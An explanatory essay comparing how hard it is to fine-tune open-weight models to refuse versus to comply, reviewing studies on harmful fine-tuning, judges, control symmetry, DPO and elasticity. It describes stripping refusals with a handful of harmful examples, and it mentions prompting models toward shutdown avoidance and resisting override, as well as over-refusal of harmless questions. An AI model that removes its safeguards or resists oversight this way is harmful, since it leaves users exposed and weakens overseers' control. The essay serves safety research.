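# Is it as hard to make an open AI model refuse as to make it comply? Fine-tuning in both directions and the durability of built-in safeguards

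## How open models are taught to refuse and how that training can be changed

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights, the billions of numbers set during training, anyone can download, run and modify. Developers commonly train such a model to decline harmful requests before they release it. Anyone who downloads it can then train it further, to decline either more requests or fewer. How the two efforts compare matters in practice because open-weight models are widely used. In August 2026, seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were Chinese-built and open-weight, according to a Mozilla report cited in Hall's *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*.

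### From predicting text to declining requests

A language model's training begins with pre-training. The developer feeds the model an enormous body of text and repeatedly adjusts its weights so that it assigns a higher probability to the token (a word or piece of a word) that comes next. The resulting model can continue a recipe or a threatening letter with equal fluency, but it does not reliably answer questions, let alone decline some of them.

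Those habits come from post-training, which is far shorter than pre-training. The Allen Institute for AI published every stage of its Olmo 3 models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports up to 5.9 trillion tokens for pre-training and, for the larger model, roughly 47 days of base training and 9 days of post-training. The nine days include repeated runs of each post-training stage to compare settings, so the final model itself needed less. Safety is only part of post-training. *Wolof-Adapted Industry-Ready Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) counts 26,706 safety examples in one of the Olmo 3 datasets, about a tenth of the total.

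Post-training usually opens with supervised fine-tuning. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a comparatively small dataset, and in the supervised kind each example consists of a request and the response the developer wants. Take the request "Write a cruel note to my coworker." A safety example pairs it with a refusal, perhaps "I'd rather not write something meant to hurt him, but I can help you raise the problem." A compliance example pairs the same request with the note. In either case training minimises the quantity that *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) writes, in essence, as

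−Σ log π(yₜ | x, y₍<ₜ₎)

where x is the request, yₜ is the t-th token of the wanted response, y₍<ₜ₎ stands for the tokens before it, and π is the probability the model assigns. Put in words, each next token of the wanted response becomes more likely, given the request and the response so far. The formula has no term for harm. It applies to whatever response the dataset contains.

The next stage, preference training, uses comparisons between responses. In its classic form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank several responses to the same request, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their rankings. The developer then trains the language model to earn high rewards. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that this training usually includes a penalty for straying far from the model's starting point. Newer methods leave out the reward model, and *Reinforcement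 Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes them as optimising the same objective directly from pairs of responses. For the coworker's note, the developer would mark the refusal as preferred and the note as rejected.

*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) found several examples in Olmo 3's post-training data that teach a model to comply with unsafe requests. Scores on safety benchmarks also fell during preference training. A developer's own post-training can therefore unintentionally weaken the refusals it is also meant to teach.

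A model needs little refusal data to learn to refuse plainly worded harmful requests. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) took three models with no safety training and fine-tuned them on 20,000 general-purpose instructions plus 100 to 2,000 safety examples. A few hundred safety examples, about 3% of the data, made the models substantially safer with no significant loss on standard benchmarks. With larger amounts, the models began to refuse harmless questions that resembled harmful ones, such as "How can I kill weeds?" *Discern Truth from Falsehood* gives a rule of thumb that training data with about 5% refusals produces safe replies to about 95% of toxic requests, but it takes the figure from Bianchi and colleagues, so it does not independently confirm their result.

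### What counts as a refusal, and how researchers count

A refusal is a response that declines what the user asked for, but the line between refusing and answering is not sharp. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) distinguishes a bare "I can't help with that" from a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives. It also describes a response between refusing and answering in full, the safe-completion, which offers general guidance but leaves out operational detail. The training multiplies a helpfulness score by a safety score, each between 0 and 1, so a severe violation scores zero however useful it is, and an unhelpful refusal scores low. The team adopted this method because older refusal training depended too much on wording. For example, OpenAI's o3 model fully answered a pyrotechnics question but refused a more suspiciously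 worded request for the same information.

Researchers usually measure failure by the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests to which a model gives an unsafe answer. The name comes from research on attacks, but they also use it for models that nobody has tampered with. Two papers can report very different rates for models that behave alike.

Much of the trouble lies with the judge, the procedure that decides whether a given response is unsafe. Reading thousands of responses by hand is slow, so most researchers automate the job with a keyword rule, a refusal classifier or another language model that follows written criteria. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) points out that these can yield different rates from exactly the same responses. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, write the effect down. If α is the true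 rate, the rate one should expect to see is

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

where TPR is the share of unsafe answers the judge catches and FPR the share of safe answers it wrongly flags. They imagine two systems that both give unsafe answers exactly half the time, and a judge that is right 80% of the time on each. One system comes out at 60% and the other at 46%. The arithmetic works if, for example, the judge catches 90% of unsafe answers and wrongly flags 30% of safe ones on the first system, against 76% and 16% on the second. Chouldechova and colleagues wrote about attacks through prompts, but the sum is the same for a model that someone has retrained.

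Real judges may be less than 80% accurate. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four automated judges with 6,642 human labels and found accuracy close to chance in many settings, with reported success rates often too high. However, the human labellers saw only responses that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful, so the sample left out plain refusals, which any judge gets right. The finding therefore applies to hard cases, and it casts more doubt on a ten-point gap between two papers than on a jump from near zero to 80% within one.

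Test sets differ too. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published set of 160 supposedly harmful requests and found that it included questions about using adult dating apps. They judged that only one of its ten requests on political activities clearly violated the policy the set was meant to reflect. Answering such questions is not a safety failure. The number of tries also matters. A request that draws an unsafe answer one time in a hundred has a 98% chance of drawing at least one in 392 tries, so a rate based on the worst of many responses is hardly comparable to one based on a single response.

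An attack success rate should also be reported alongside utility, the model's performance on ordinary tasks, because retraining can damage a model's general abilities. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) searched for the most harmful version of Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, and ignored everything else. Its accuracy on a test of general knowledge and reasoning fell from 59% to 18%. Such a model may agree to any request but be too impaired to help with most of them. They therefore count a retrained model only if it loses no more than a tenth of its original score. Utility matters when training a model to refuse as well, because a model that refuses every request would score perfectly on safety but be useless.

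### Safety, harmful and benign fine-tuning

Safety fine-tuning teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. Harmful fine-tuning teaches it to comply with requests it was previously trained to refuse. Benign fine-tuning uses harmless data for an ordinary task, such as sorting film reviews into favourable and unfavourable. This data includes nothing about refusal, so "benign" does not mean that the resulting model is safe.

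In their survey *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) place harmful and benign fine-tuning on one scale, the proportion of harmful examples in the data, with benign fine-tuning at zero. As that proportion rose in their experiments, the model gave more harmful answers but its accuracy on the ordinary task barely changed, so testing only that task would not have revealed the problem.

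### Safeguards inside and outside the weights

Trained refusal is a model-based safeguard, which means it is stored in the weights and anyone who copies them also copies the refusals. External safeguards, such as filters that screen requests and answers or controls on who can hold an account, operate outside the weights. For example, Anthropic screens queries to its closed models for hacking and biological weapons risks and can shut down accounts, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an *MIT Technology Review* report.

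External safeguards work because the company runs the model on its own computers and can make every request pass through those safeguards. A downloaded model runs on somebody else's machine. The developer can publish a filter alongside the weights, but the filter is a separate program that whoever controls the machine can choose not to run. The developer also can't revoke copies that have already been downloaded. Hossain and colleagues point out that defences applied during or after a customer's fine-tuning assume that a provider controls the process, and no provider does when the weights are open. The only remaining safeguards are those the developer built into the weights before release, including any training meant to make the model resist tampering.

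Some providers of closed models let customers fine-tune the models through an online service without giving them access to the weights. The provider can inspect the training data and filter the outputs, but the customer still changes the model.

### The 2023 results

In October 2023, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, tested what such changes do to refusals. They took two major models, OpenAI's closed GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's open-weight Llama-2-7b-Chat, and put 330 harmful requests from eleven categories to each, before and after fine-tuning. GPT-4 graded every response from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate was the share that received a 5. (Human labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* also used five levels but counted everything from 3 upwards as harmful, so the two lines are far apart.)

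After fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, the rate of harmful responses rose from 1.8% to 88.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 50.0% for Llama-2-7b-Chat. With a hundred examples, Llama's rate reached 80.0%. Harmless data also raised the rate, but by less. Fine-tuning on two widely used general-purpose datasets raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate from 5.5% to 31.8% and from 4.5% to 23.9%, and Llama's from well under 1% to 16.1% and 12.1%. The starting rates vary because each dataset came with its own standing instructions to the model. Mixing refusals into the data only partly helped. When Qi and colleagues added a hundred safety examples to a hundred harmful ones, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate rose to 23.0% instead of 91.8%, still far above its original 1.8%.

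In January 2024 the same researchers presented their findings to policymakers in a Stanford brief, *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-tuning* (Henderson, Qi and colleagues, 2024). They stress that removing GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards had cost less than $0.20. The retrained models also answered kinds of harmful request that the ten examples had not covered, so the researchers infer that fine-tuning had removed a restraint rather than taught new behaviour. They call for research on the "asymmetry in cost for encoding versus removing safety guardrails".

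That phrase has long been in use, but the comparison behind it is looser than it sounds. It sets all of OpenAI's and Meta's safety training, which Qi and colleagues put at thousands or millions of examples and which had to withstand users actively trying to get around it, against a change in how two models answered 330 requests. In the same year, Bianchi and colleagues used a few hundred examples to teach models to refuse reasonably well. Their models had never learned to refuse and their tests were mostly straightforward, so their figure isn't fairly comparable to the companies' efforts either. But it does suggest that the effort needed to teach basic refusal is much closer to the effort needed to remove it than the phrase implies.

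Newer models still have this weakness. Hossain and colleagues tested 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters against nine kinds of tampering, including fine-tuning. They scored responses from 0 to 1 for how fully, specifically and convincingly the model complied. In the worst case for each model, the average score was above 0.74, and the model kept at least nine-tenths of its utility. Benign fine-tuning also raised the scores. Some of the 21 were base models, which rarely refuse to begin with, so the count slightly overstates the effect of tampering. But the instruction-tuned models did no better as a group, and in smaller trials two larger ones, with 32 and 70 billion parameters, scored 0.86 and 0.93.

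### Ease of teaching and durability

Results like these bear more directly on whether a model's refusals last than on whether refusal is harder to teach than compliance, though people often cite them as proof that it is. Even if a model were exactly as easy to train towards refusing as towards complying, its refusals would last only until somebody trained it the other way. Equal ease would therefore not reassure a developer who wanted the safeguard to survive release. Conversely, a developer might put a lot of work into teaching refusals and get ones that are hard to remove.

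Qi and colleagues measured how little fine-tuning it took to make refusing models comply. They did not test the reverse by training a compliant model on ten refusals. Comparing the difficulty of the two directions would need both experiments, run with the same number of examples, the same test requests, and the same judge, followed by a check of each model's utility.

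## The view that fine-tuning works equally well in either direction

The simplest argument for symmetry is that the formula for supervised fine-tuning has no term for harm. If two copies of a model are trained on the same requests, one with refusals and the other with full answers, the training performs the same operations on both. On this view, the copies should change by about the same amount. Any difference would come from where the model started, how the examples were written or how the results were scored, not from refusal being harder to learn than compliance.

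### Control symmetry

*Control Symmetry*, a post recruiting volunteers for a project at AI Safety Camp 2024 (a part-time research programme), named the idea. It defines control symmetry as the degree to which a method for steering an agent towards one end works equally well towards the opposite end. The post focuses on the side effects of safety research. If a technique for making models less inclined to seek power also works in reverse, publishing it helps people with bad intentions as much as people with good ones.

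Domenic Rosati's plan for the project, *Asymmetric control in LLMs*, makes a similar complaint about model editing, which changes particular facts stored in a model. Researchers hoped to use editing to correct models' mistakes, but the main benchmark for editing scores a method by how well it makes a model less truthful.

The post's central example comes from *Representation Engineering* (2023), a paper led by the Center for AI Safety. One of its methods fine-tunes small add-on weight matrices to shift the model's internal activity along a direction associated with a concept, and a plus or minus sign sets which way it shifts. The researchers applied this method to two sizes of Llama 2 chat model, which then played 30 text-based games from MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark that labels choices involving behavior such as deception, killing and seeking power. In the scores below, an agent that chose at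 random would get 100.

| Score | Trained to raise it | No control | Trained to lower it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power, 7B model | 108.0 | 106.2 | 100.0 |
| Power, 13B model | 105.5 | 105.4 | 99.9 |
| Immorality, 7B model | 110.0 | 100.2 | 93.5 |
| Immorality, 13B model | 97.6 | 96.6 | 92.4 |

The post relies on every score having moved in the intended direction, but the numbers don't support its further claim that the technique works "equally" in both. The technique lowered the smaller model's power score by 6.2 points but raised it by only 1.8. For the larger model, the figures were 5.5 and 0.1. The smaller model's immorality score was the exception, rising by 9.8 points and falling by 6.7. In the other three of the four comparisons, scores moved further in the safer direction. If anything, this standard example of control symmetry suggests that the safer direction is easier, but these are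 single averages without margins of error, and a difference of a few points could be noise.

The post suggests that factuality is a likely exception. True statements are consistent with one another because they describe the same world. A model steered towards falsehood would accumulate contradictions, which might eventually damage its general abilities. *Representation Engineering* offers only slight evidence on this. Steering towards honesty raised the smaller model's accuracy on a test of common misconceptions from 31.0% to 42.3%, and steering the other way made a model that had been answering correctly place the world's highest mountain in the United States. Single falsehoods are evidently easy to produce, but this example doesn't test whether thousands of them would damage a model's general abilities.

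Fine-tuning probably works equally well in either direction for refusal, even if it doesn't for factuality. "I can't help with that" and a complete answer are both compatible with everything else the model has learned, so training it towards either one doesn't create contradictions.

### The reply from the orthogonality thesis

A commenter on *Control Symmetry* thought the search for asymmetric methods was close to hopeless. The commenter appealed to the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an AI of any level of intelligence could have almost any goal. If so, a method that can make an AI nice to humans can very likely also make it nice to man-eating tigers. From there, the commenter wrote, it is "a fairly small step" to the conclusion that asymmetric control doesn't exist.

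That step needs more support than the orthogonality thesis provides. The thesis concerns which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not how much work it takes to get from one to another, and a pre-trained model already starts from a particular combination. The commenter partly concedes this, noting that language models learn from human writing, that most people are moderately decent, and that psychopaths and fictional supervillains make up a small part of the text. This might tilt a model slightly towards decency, and the commenter ends by allowing for "mildly asymmetric" methods.

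Whatever tilt the text produces, developers can change it. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on varying amounts of text about how AI systems behave. Extra documents about misaligned AI made the models behave worse. Extra documents about well-behaved AI cut their misalignment score from 45% to 9%. The effects weakened during post-training but did not disappear. A starting point that favours one direction is therefore compatible with the symmetry view, as long as somebody could have built a starting point that favours the other. (Research on elasticity, the proposed tendency of fine-tuned models to return to their pre-training behaviour, suggests that the tilt runs against safety training.)

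Rosati's plan did not assume that asymmetric control was possible ("Not convinced? Neither are we"). Most of the project would involve defining symmetry and measuring it in existing methods, because nobody had done so. The "moonshot" was to build a method that worked only for good ends, an aim close to what others call immunisation.

### Steering without retraining

Some of the clearest two-way results come from methods that leave the weights alone. Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, used the same games as *Representation Engineering* but steered the players from outside. At each turn the agent picks an action with probability

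(1 − α) × P(agent) + α × P(classifier)

where P(agent) reflects what the agent learned about winning the game, P(classifier) reflects a separate model's estimate of whether an action involves, for example, deception, and α sets how much weight the classifier gets. A switch determines whether the classifier favours such actions or avoids them, so the controls are symmetrical by design.

The results were less symmetrical than the method. For agents trained only to win, giving the classifier full control cut total ethical violations from 162 to about 95, on the scale where random play scores 100. The team then used the classifier to steer agents that had learned to avoid harm towards violations. Deception, killing and intended harm rose nearly to the levels of the agents trained only to win, but unfairness, trespassing and stealing rose only a little. Mujtaba and colleagues suggest that some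 violations come up less often in the games, which makes it harder to steer an agent towards them. If so, the asymmetry came from the test rather than the method.

In *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, Hoscilowicz (2026) steered language models with prompts. Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different goals would adopt similar intermediate strategies, such as avoiding shutdown or copying themselves. Hoscilowicz tested six versions of Alibaba's Qwen3 model on 76 scenarios that invite such behaviour, adding a short instruction to each. One instruction encouraged the model to protect its ability to finish the task, and the other required it to be transparent and accept being overridden. A judge model, GPT-5.2, labelled the responses.

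The 30-billion-parameter Instruct model, which has had post-training, gave worrying responses in 81.69% of cases with the first instruction and 2.82% with the second. Base models, which have had only pre-training, were less steerable. Their rates differed by 35 and 42 percentage points between the two instructions, compared with 68 to 79 for the post-trained models. Post-training seems to make a model easier for anyone to direct, not only its developer.

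Hoscilowicz distinguishes authorised steerability, the ability of developers and ordinary users to get the behaviour they intend, from unauthorised steerability, the ability of attackers to get behaviour the developer has ruled out. A model needs a lot of the first to be safe and little of the second to be secure. Hoscilowicz argues that the two are hard to separate in open-weight models because the same techniques serve both. This argument applies control symmetry to model releases.

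The experiment is only indirect evidence about fine-tuning, though. A prompt doesn't alter the weights. It relies on the model's existing ability to follow instructions, which probably explains why the base models responded less, whereas fine-tuning changes what the model does without such an instruction. The behaviour also lasts only as long as the instruction stays in the prompt, so the results don't tell us about durability. The experiment doesn't compare effort either, since both instructions are short and easy to write, while the dispute over fine-tuning is about how many examples and how much computing each direction needs.

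Hoscilowicz also reports no results for the scenarios without either instruction. Without that baseline, the study cannot show where the unsteered model would fall between 2.82% and 81.69%, or which instruction moved it further. Hoscilowicz expects that fine-tuning could push the rates further up or down and leaves testing that to future work.

### Swapping the labels in preference training

Preference training gives the symmetry view its most precise form. Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*, is one of the methods that need no reward model. For a single pair of answers, one chosen and one rejected, training minimises

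−log σ(m)

where σ(m) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵐ), a curve that rises from 0 to 1, and

m = β × [log(π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)) − log(π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected))]

Here π is the probability the model in training gives an answer, π_ref is the probability a frozen reference model gives it, and β is a constant that sets the scale. The value m measures how much more the model in training favors the chosen answer than the reference does. The reference is normally the model as it was before this training, so m starts at zero even if the model already strongly favors one answer. For example, a model that refuses 99% of harmful requests starts at m = 0 because its reference refuses just as often.

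Swapping the labels makes the refusal the rejected answer and the harmful response the chosen one. The two terms in the brackets change places, so m becomes −m and the loss becomes −log σ(−m), while everything else stays the same.

How strongly each version changes the model depends on the slope of its loss. The slope is −σ(−m) for the original labels and σ(m) for the swapped labels. Rafailov and colleagues describe the size of the slope as a weight, which is larger when the model ranks the pair wrongly. At m = 0 both weights are 0.5, so the first update towards compliance is the first update towards refusal with its sign reversed.

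The two weights become unequal as training proceeds. Suppose safety training has brought m to 3. Further safety training on the same pair now has a weight of σ(−3), about 0.05, because the model has nearly finished learning this example. Training with swapped labels has a weight of σ(3), about 0.95. The weight for reversal is about twenty times as large, which looks like the asymmetry that the symmetry view denies.

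But the figure depends on keeping the old reference model. If the person retraining the model makes the current model the new reference, m returns to zero and both weights are 0.5 again. This is also the more realistic case for an open-weight model, because Rafailov and colleagues recommend using the model that training starts from as the reference, and someone who downloads a released model starts from that model.

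A rough calculation shows how much the choice of reference matters over a longer run. If m changes at a speed proportional to the weight, moving it from 0 to 3 takes about 22 units of training, because the push weakens as the margin grows. Moving it back to 0 takes about 4 units with the old reference, but moving the same distance with a new reference takes about 22. Real models don't move this evenly, but the shorter return has nothing to do with harm. If the first round of training had taught compliance, refusal would come back in about 4 units with the old reference.

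Equal changes in m can also look unequal when researchers report percentages. Suppose β = 1 and a model refuses with a probability of 95% and otherwise complies. Moving m by 3 towards compliance raises the compliance rate from 5% to about 51%, a change of 46 percentage points. Moving it by 3 towards refusal lowers the rate to about 0.3%, a change of less than 5 points. Any experiment that starts with a model that usually refuses and measures change in percentage points will therefore tend to make compliance look easier to teach, and many of the best-known experiments start with such a model.

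### Where the algebra stops

The symmetry is in the loss, which controls only how likely one answer is relative to the other. Both answers can become less likely as long as the rejected one falls faster, and the lost probability must then go to some third answer. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. In one of their simplest tests, they trained a small model to prefer "No" to "Never". The probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, while "Yes" became more likely.

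The same thing happened when Razin and colleagues used DPO solely to make two moderately safe models refuse unsafe requests more often. The refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. For more than 70% of the requests, both the preferred and the rejected answer were refusals, so making the rejected one less likely also made similar refusals less likely. Refusal rates did not drop when the researchers trained only on the pairs with the most clearly distinct answers.

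In the one-word tests, the unintended effect occurred in both directions: training a model to prefer "Sure" to "Yes" made "No" and "Never" more likely. This suggests that refusal may not be the more fragile behaviour. The refusal experiments are harder to reconcile with symmetry. When Razin and colleagues trained only on pairs in which neither answer was a refusal, refusals fell again, though one might have expected them to rise. The comparison is incomplete because the team didn't test whether teaching compliance could backfire in the same way. Their results do show, however, that symmetrical training formulas don't guarantee symmetrical behaviour.

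### A matched test and its arithmetic

In *Overriding Safety Protections of Open-Source Models*, Kumar (2024) ran an early experiment that fine-tuned one model in both directions. The model was a compressed version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, and the training data was one set of prompts, each with a safe answer and an unsafe one. Kumar trained one copy on the safe answers and another on the unsafe answers with the same settings, then tested the original and both copies on 320 harmful requests. Llama Guard, an automated safety classifier, judged the responses.

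| Model | Safe responses | Unsafe responses | Unsafe share, from the counts | Rate printed in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 189 | 131 | 40.9% | 59.06% |
| After harmful fine-tuning | 19 | 301 | 94.1% | 94.06% |
| After safety fine-tuning | 298 | 22 | 6.9% | 7.38% |

Two of the printed rates don't match the counts. The 59.06% for the starting model is the share of safe responses, 189 out of 320. The 7.38% for the safety-trained model is 22 unsafe responses divided by 298 safe ones, but Kumar's formula divides unsafe responses by the total.

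The second error is trivial, but the first could reverse the result. If the counts are right, harmful fine-tuning moved the rate by 53 points and safety fine-tuning by 34, so compliance was easier to teach. If the printed starting rate is right and the two counts in that row were swapped, the shifts are 35 and 52 points, so refusal was easier. Kumar's headline findings, a rise of 35% and a fall of 51.68%, use the printed rates. It is unclear from the table alone which figure is wrong.

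Converting the rates to log-odds, which corrects for the way percentages bunch up near 0 and 100, doesn't settle which shift was larger. The shifts are 3.1 for harmful and 2.2 for safety fine-tuning when calculated from the counts, but 2.4 and 3.0 when calculated from the printed starting rate. The experiment shows that one model moved a long way in both directions after similar training, but not which direction was easier. With one model and one training run for each direction, it would be weak evidence on that question even if the table were consistent.

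Later studies could still benefit from starting, as this one did, with a model near the middle of the scale. At either 41% or 59%, the model had room to move in both directions.

Kumar also tested the models' general knowledge with 1,000 trivia questions. The starting model scored 55.1%, the safety-trained copy 55.5% and the harmful copy 52.1%, so neither kind of training reduced accuracy much. The difference was larger when a false statement came before the question, for example that Angola gained independence from Spain. The starting model then scored 49.2%, the safety-trained copy 44.4% and the harmful copy 29.1%. This fits the suggestion in *Control Symmetry* that truth and falsehood are not symmetrical, but only loosely, because Kumar trained neither copy to say false things. Perhaps training a model to comply with any request also makes it more likely to accept a false premise.

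### Newer two-way experiments

Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025) ran a cleaner comparison in *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*, though on values rather than refusals. They fine-tuned three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on survey questions about ten human values, such as security and achievement. For each value, they trained one version of the model to rate the relevant statements 1, the lowest rating, and another to rate them 6, the highest. The ratings for the other nine values stayed as they were.

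To test whether the training affected more than survey answers, the team asked the models to judge everyday disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Training a value down shifted the models' judgements in the expected direction by an average of 5.0, 10.5 and 18.3 percentage points for Falcon3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3. Training it up shifted them the opposite way by 0.6, 3.6 and 2.1 points, so the downward effect was about three to nine times larger.

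The apparent asymmetry may partly reflect the models' initial ratings. Nie and colleagues point out that the models already rated most values highly, which left less room for an increase. The upward training examples also differed much less from the models' existing ratings, because a statement rated 5 can go up by only one point but down by four. This is another form of Kumar's baseline problem, and a fair test would need values that the models initially rated near the middle.

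Another of their findings may matter more for refusals. Training on one value, conformity, changed the survey ratings but didn't move the judgements in the expected direction in any of the three models. The statements about conformity were mostly about restraint, such as following rules and obeying, whereas those for other values described active goals. When the team reworded the conformity statements in more active terms, all three models began to shift in the expected direction. Rewording three other values in terms of restraint weakened their effect. Refusing is also a form of restraint, so training on bare refusals might have less effect than training on equally safe answers that offer the user something else, though this is only a guess because Nie and colleagues didn't study refusals. If so, a researcher who compared bare refusals with full harmful answers could mistake a difference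 in wording for a difference between directions.

*The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026) tests six fine-tuning methods on four safety-trained models, both to undo the safety training and to restore it. Their success varied by method, and different datasets had different effects in each direction. There may therefore be no single ratio between the effort of breaking safety training and the effort of repairing it, and anyone who quotes one needs to say which method and data produced it.

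## The view that pre-training pulls models away from safety training

Under the symmetry view, a model's starting point may still favour one direction. In *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024), Ji, Wang and colleagues argue that every language model starts with such a bias because pre-training uses far more data than safety training. If their theory of elasticity is right, refusal is harder to teach than compliance and easier to lose, and almost any later training could weaken it. The paper won a best paper award at the 2025 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics.

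Elasticity has two parts. Resistance is the tendency of a pre-trained model to keep its original behaviour when somebody trains it to do something else. Rebound is the tendency of a model, when somebody reverses the direction of training, to return faster the further alignment training had moved it. Ji and colleagues call it inverse alignment when a developer trains a model on one dataset and somebody else then uses a much smaller one to bring it back close to where it began. A model is elastic if a simple procedure can achieve this. The definition does not require the smaller dataset to be harmful.

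### A model as a compressor

The theory rests on a link between prediction and compression. A file compressor gives short codes to common patterns and long codes to rare ones. A language model's probabilities can be used to compress text in the same way. A token with probability p takes about −log₂ p bits, so a probability of 1/2 takes 1 bit and a probability of 1/1,024 takes 10. Apart from the choice of units, the average number of bits per token is the loss that training minimises. If a model starts to compress its safety data less well, it now assigns lower probability to the refusals in that data.

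Ji and colleagues consider three datasets: the pre-training data D₁, the alignment data D₂ and some new data D₃. They write k for |D₁|/|D₂|, which is very large, and l for |D₃|/|D₂|, which is small. Their theorem is

dγ₂/dl = Θ(k × dγ₁/dl)

where γ₁ and γ₂ measure how well the model compresses D₁ and D₂, and Θ means that the two sides are equal up to a constant factor. As new data arrives, compression of the alignment data changes about k times as fast as compression of the pre-training data.

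A model might be trained on a trillion tokens of pre-training data and a billion tokens of alignment data, so that k is 1,000, and then on 10 million new tokens. If the new training changes the code for the pre-training data by 0.0001 bits per token, it changes the code for the alignment data by about 0.1 bits per token. The change for the pre-training data is negligible. But if the new training lengthens the alignment code, a 20-token refusal becomes about a quarter as likely, because its code grows by 2 bits (20 × 0.1) and each extra bit halves its probability.

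Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end. The same force runs through both, and force equals stiffness times stretch, so the stiff spring stretches far less than the soft one. Dataset size corresponds to stiffness, and the change in compression corresponds to stretch. In the example, a trillion times 0.0001 and a billion times 0.1 both come to 100 million bits. The analogy captures the ratio, but it also suggests a spontaneous return that isn't in the mathematics. A stretched spring snaps back when released, whereas a model's weights stay the same until somebody trains them again.

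The direction of the change is also less clear from the theorem than its size. Ji and colleagues conclude that new data makes the compression of both D₁ and D₂ worse, although by their own formula the rise in γ that they describe as worse compression should mean better compression. But before D₃ is added, their idealised model already has the shortest possible total code for D₁ and D₂. A very small change from that minimum leaves the total almost unchanged, so if the code for one dataset gets longer, the code for the other must get shorter by about the same amount. The factor of k still holds after this correction, and even follows from it, but which dataset becomes harder to compress now depends on D₃. If D₃ resembles the pre-training data, the alignment data becomes harder to compress, and if D₃ resembles the alignment data, the pre-training data does.

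### Joint compression and training in sequence

A more basic problem is that the theorem describes a model that compresses all three datasets at once, while real models are trained on them one after another. By the time someone fine-tunes a released model, the pre-training data is no longer in use.

Suppose the pre-training data contains 1,000 replies to a certain kind of request, of which 100 are refusals, and safety training adds ten more replies, all refusals. A model that compressed everything jointly would refuse with a probability of 110/1,010, or about 11%, up from 10%. Safety training would barely work, yet it worked for Bianchi and colleagues with a few hundred examples. Recent training evidently has far more influence than its share of the data would suggest, although it also helps that a model can distinguish a chat from a web page and learn different behavior for each.

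This suggests a simpler explanation for fragile refusals, which is that the latest training outweighs what came before. If so, harmful fine-tuning will override safety training without any pull from pre-training, and safety training will override harmful fine-tuning in the same way. To support elasticity, an experiment has to show that moving a model back toward its pre-trained behavior is easier than moving it away.

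### The resistance experiment

Ji and colleagues designed their first experiment to show this. They fine-tuned three Llama models, with 7, 8 and 13 billion parameters, on general instructions, truthful answers or safe answers, and saved a copy after each third of the training. Each copy then answered a set of new prompts. The team trained later copies on the answers of earlier ones, which they call inverse alignment, and earlier copies on the answers of later ones, which they call forward alignment. A lower training loss means a model fits its target answers better.

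The inverse direction had the lower loss in all 27 comparisons, but the gaps varied enormously. These four all involve the second and third copies:

| Model and data | Later copy trained on earlier answers | Earlier copy trained on later answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, general instructions | 0.2268 | 0.3229 |
| Llama3-8B, safe answers | 0.2008 | 0.2427 |
| Llama2-13B, safe answers | 0.2320 | 0.2327 |
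| Llama2-7B, truthful answers | 0.1719 | 0.1721 |

For safe answers, the gap was under 6% in seven of the nine comparisons. The losses are reported without margins of error, but 27 out of 27 is hard to attribute to chance, even though the comparisons share models and data.

The pattern does not necessarily reflect resistance. The loss on a set of answers has two components: the model's distance from the source of those answers and the unpredictability of the answers themselves. If the earlier copies wrote more uniform answers, almost any model would reach a lower loss on them, and a difference of 0.0007 could easily arise this way. One could check this by training an unrelated model on both sets of answers, or by subtracting the loss each copy has on its own answers.

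There are two other possible explanations. First, the later copy has had more training on this kind of material, so it may fit any similar answers better. Second, only the later copy has already been in the other's state, and returning to a previous state might be easier than reaching a new one, whatever that previous state is. Also, every comparison was between two fine-tuned copies, so none of them measured a return to the pre-trained model itself.

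### The rebound experiment

In their second experiment, Ji and colleagues trained Gemma-2B and Llama2-7B on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. They ran a parallel test with positive and negative film reviews. Automated models scored the answers for safety and the reviews for positive tone.

The models trained on more safe examples started out safer, but their safety scores fell faster after training on a few unsafe examples, and they ended up less safe than the others. The decline then levelled off. Ji and colleagues attribute the fast fall to rebound and the levelling off to resistance, because the model was by then close to its pre-trained state.

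The crossing of the curves is better evidence than the steeper drop. If extra safety training had only added protection, the models with more of it should have stayed ahead or, at worst, ended level. A steeper drop alone would prove little, because a model that starts higher has further to fall.

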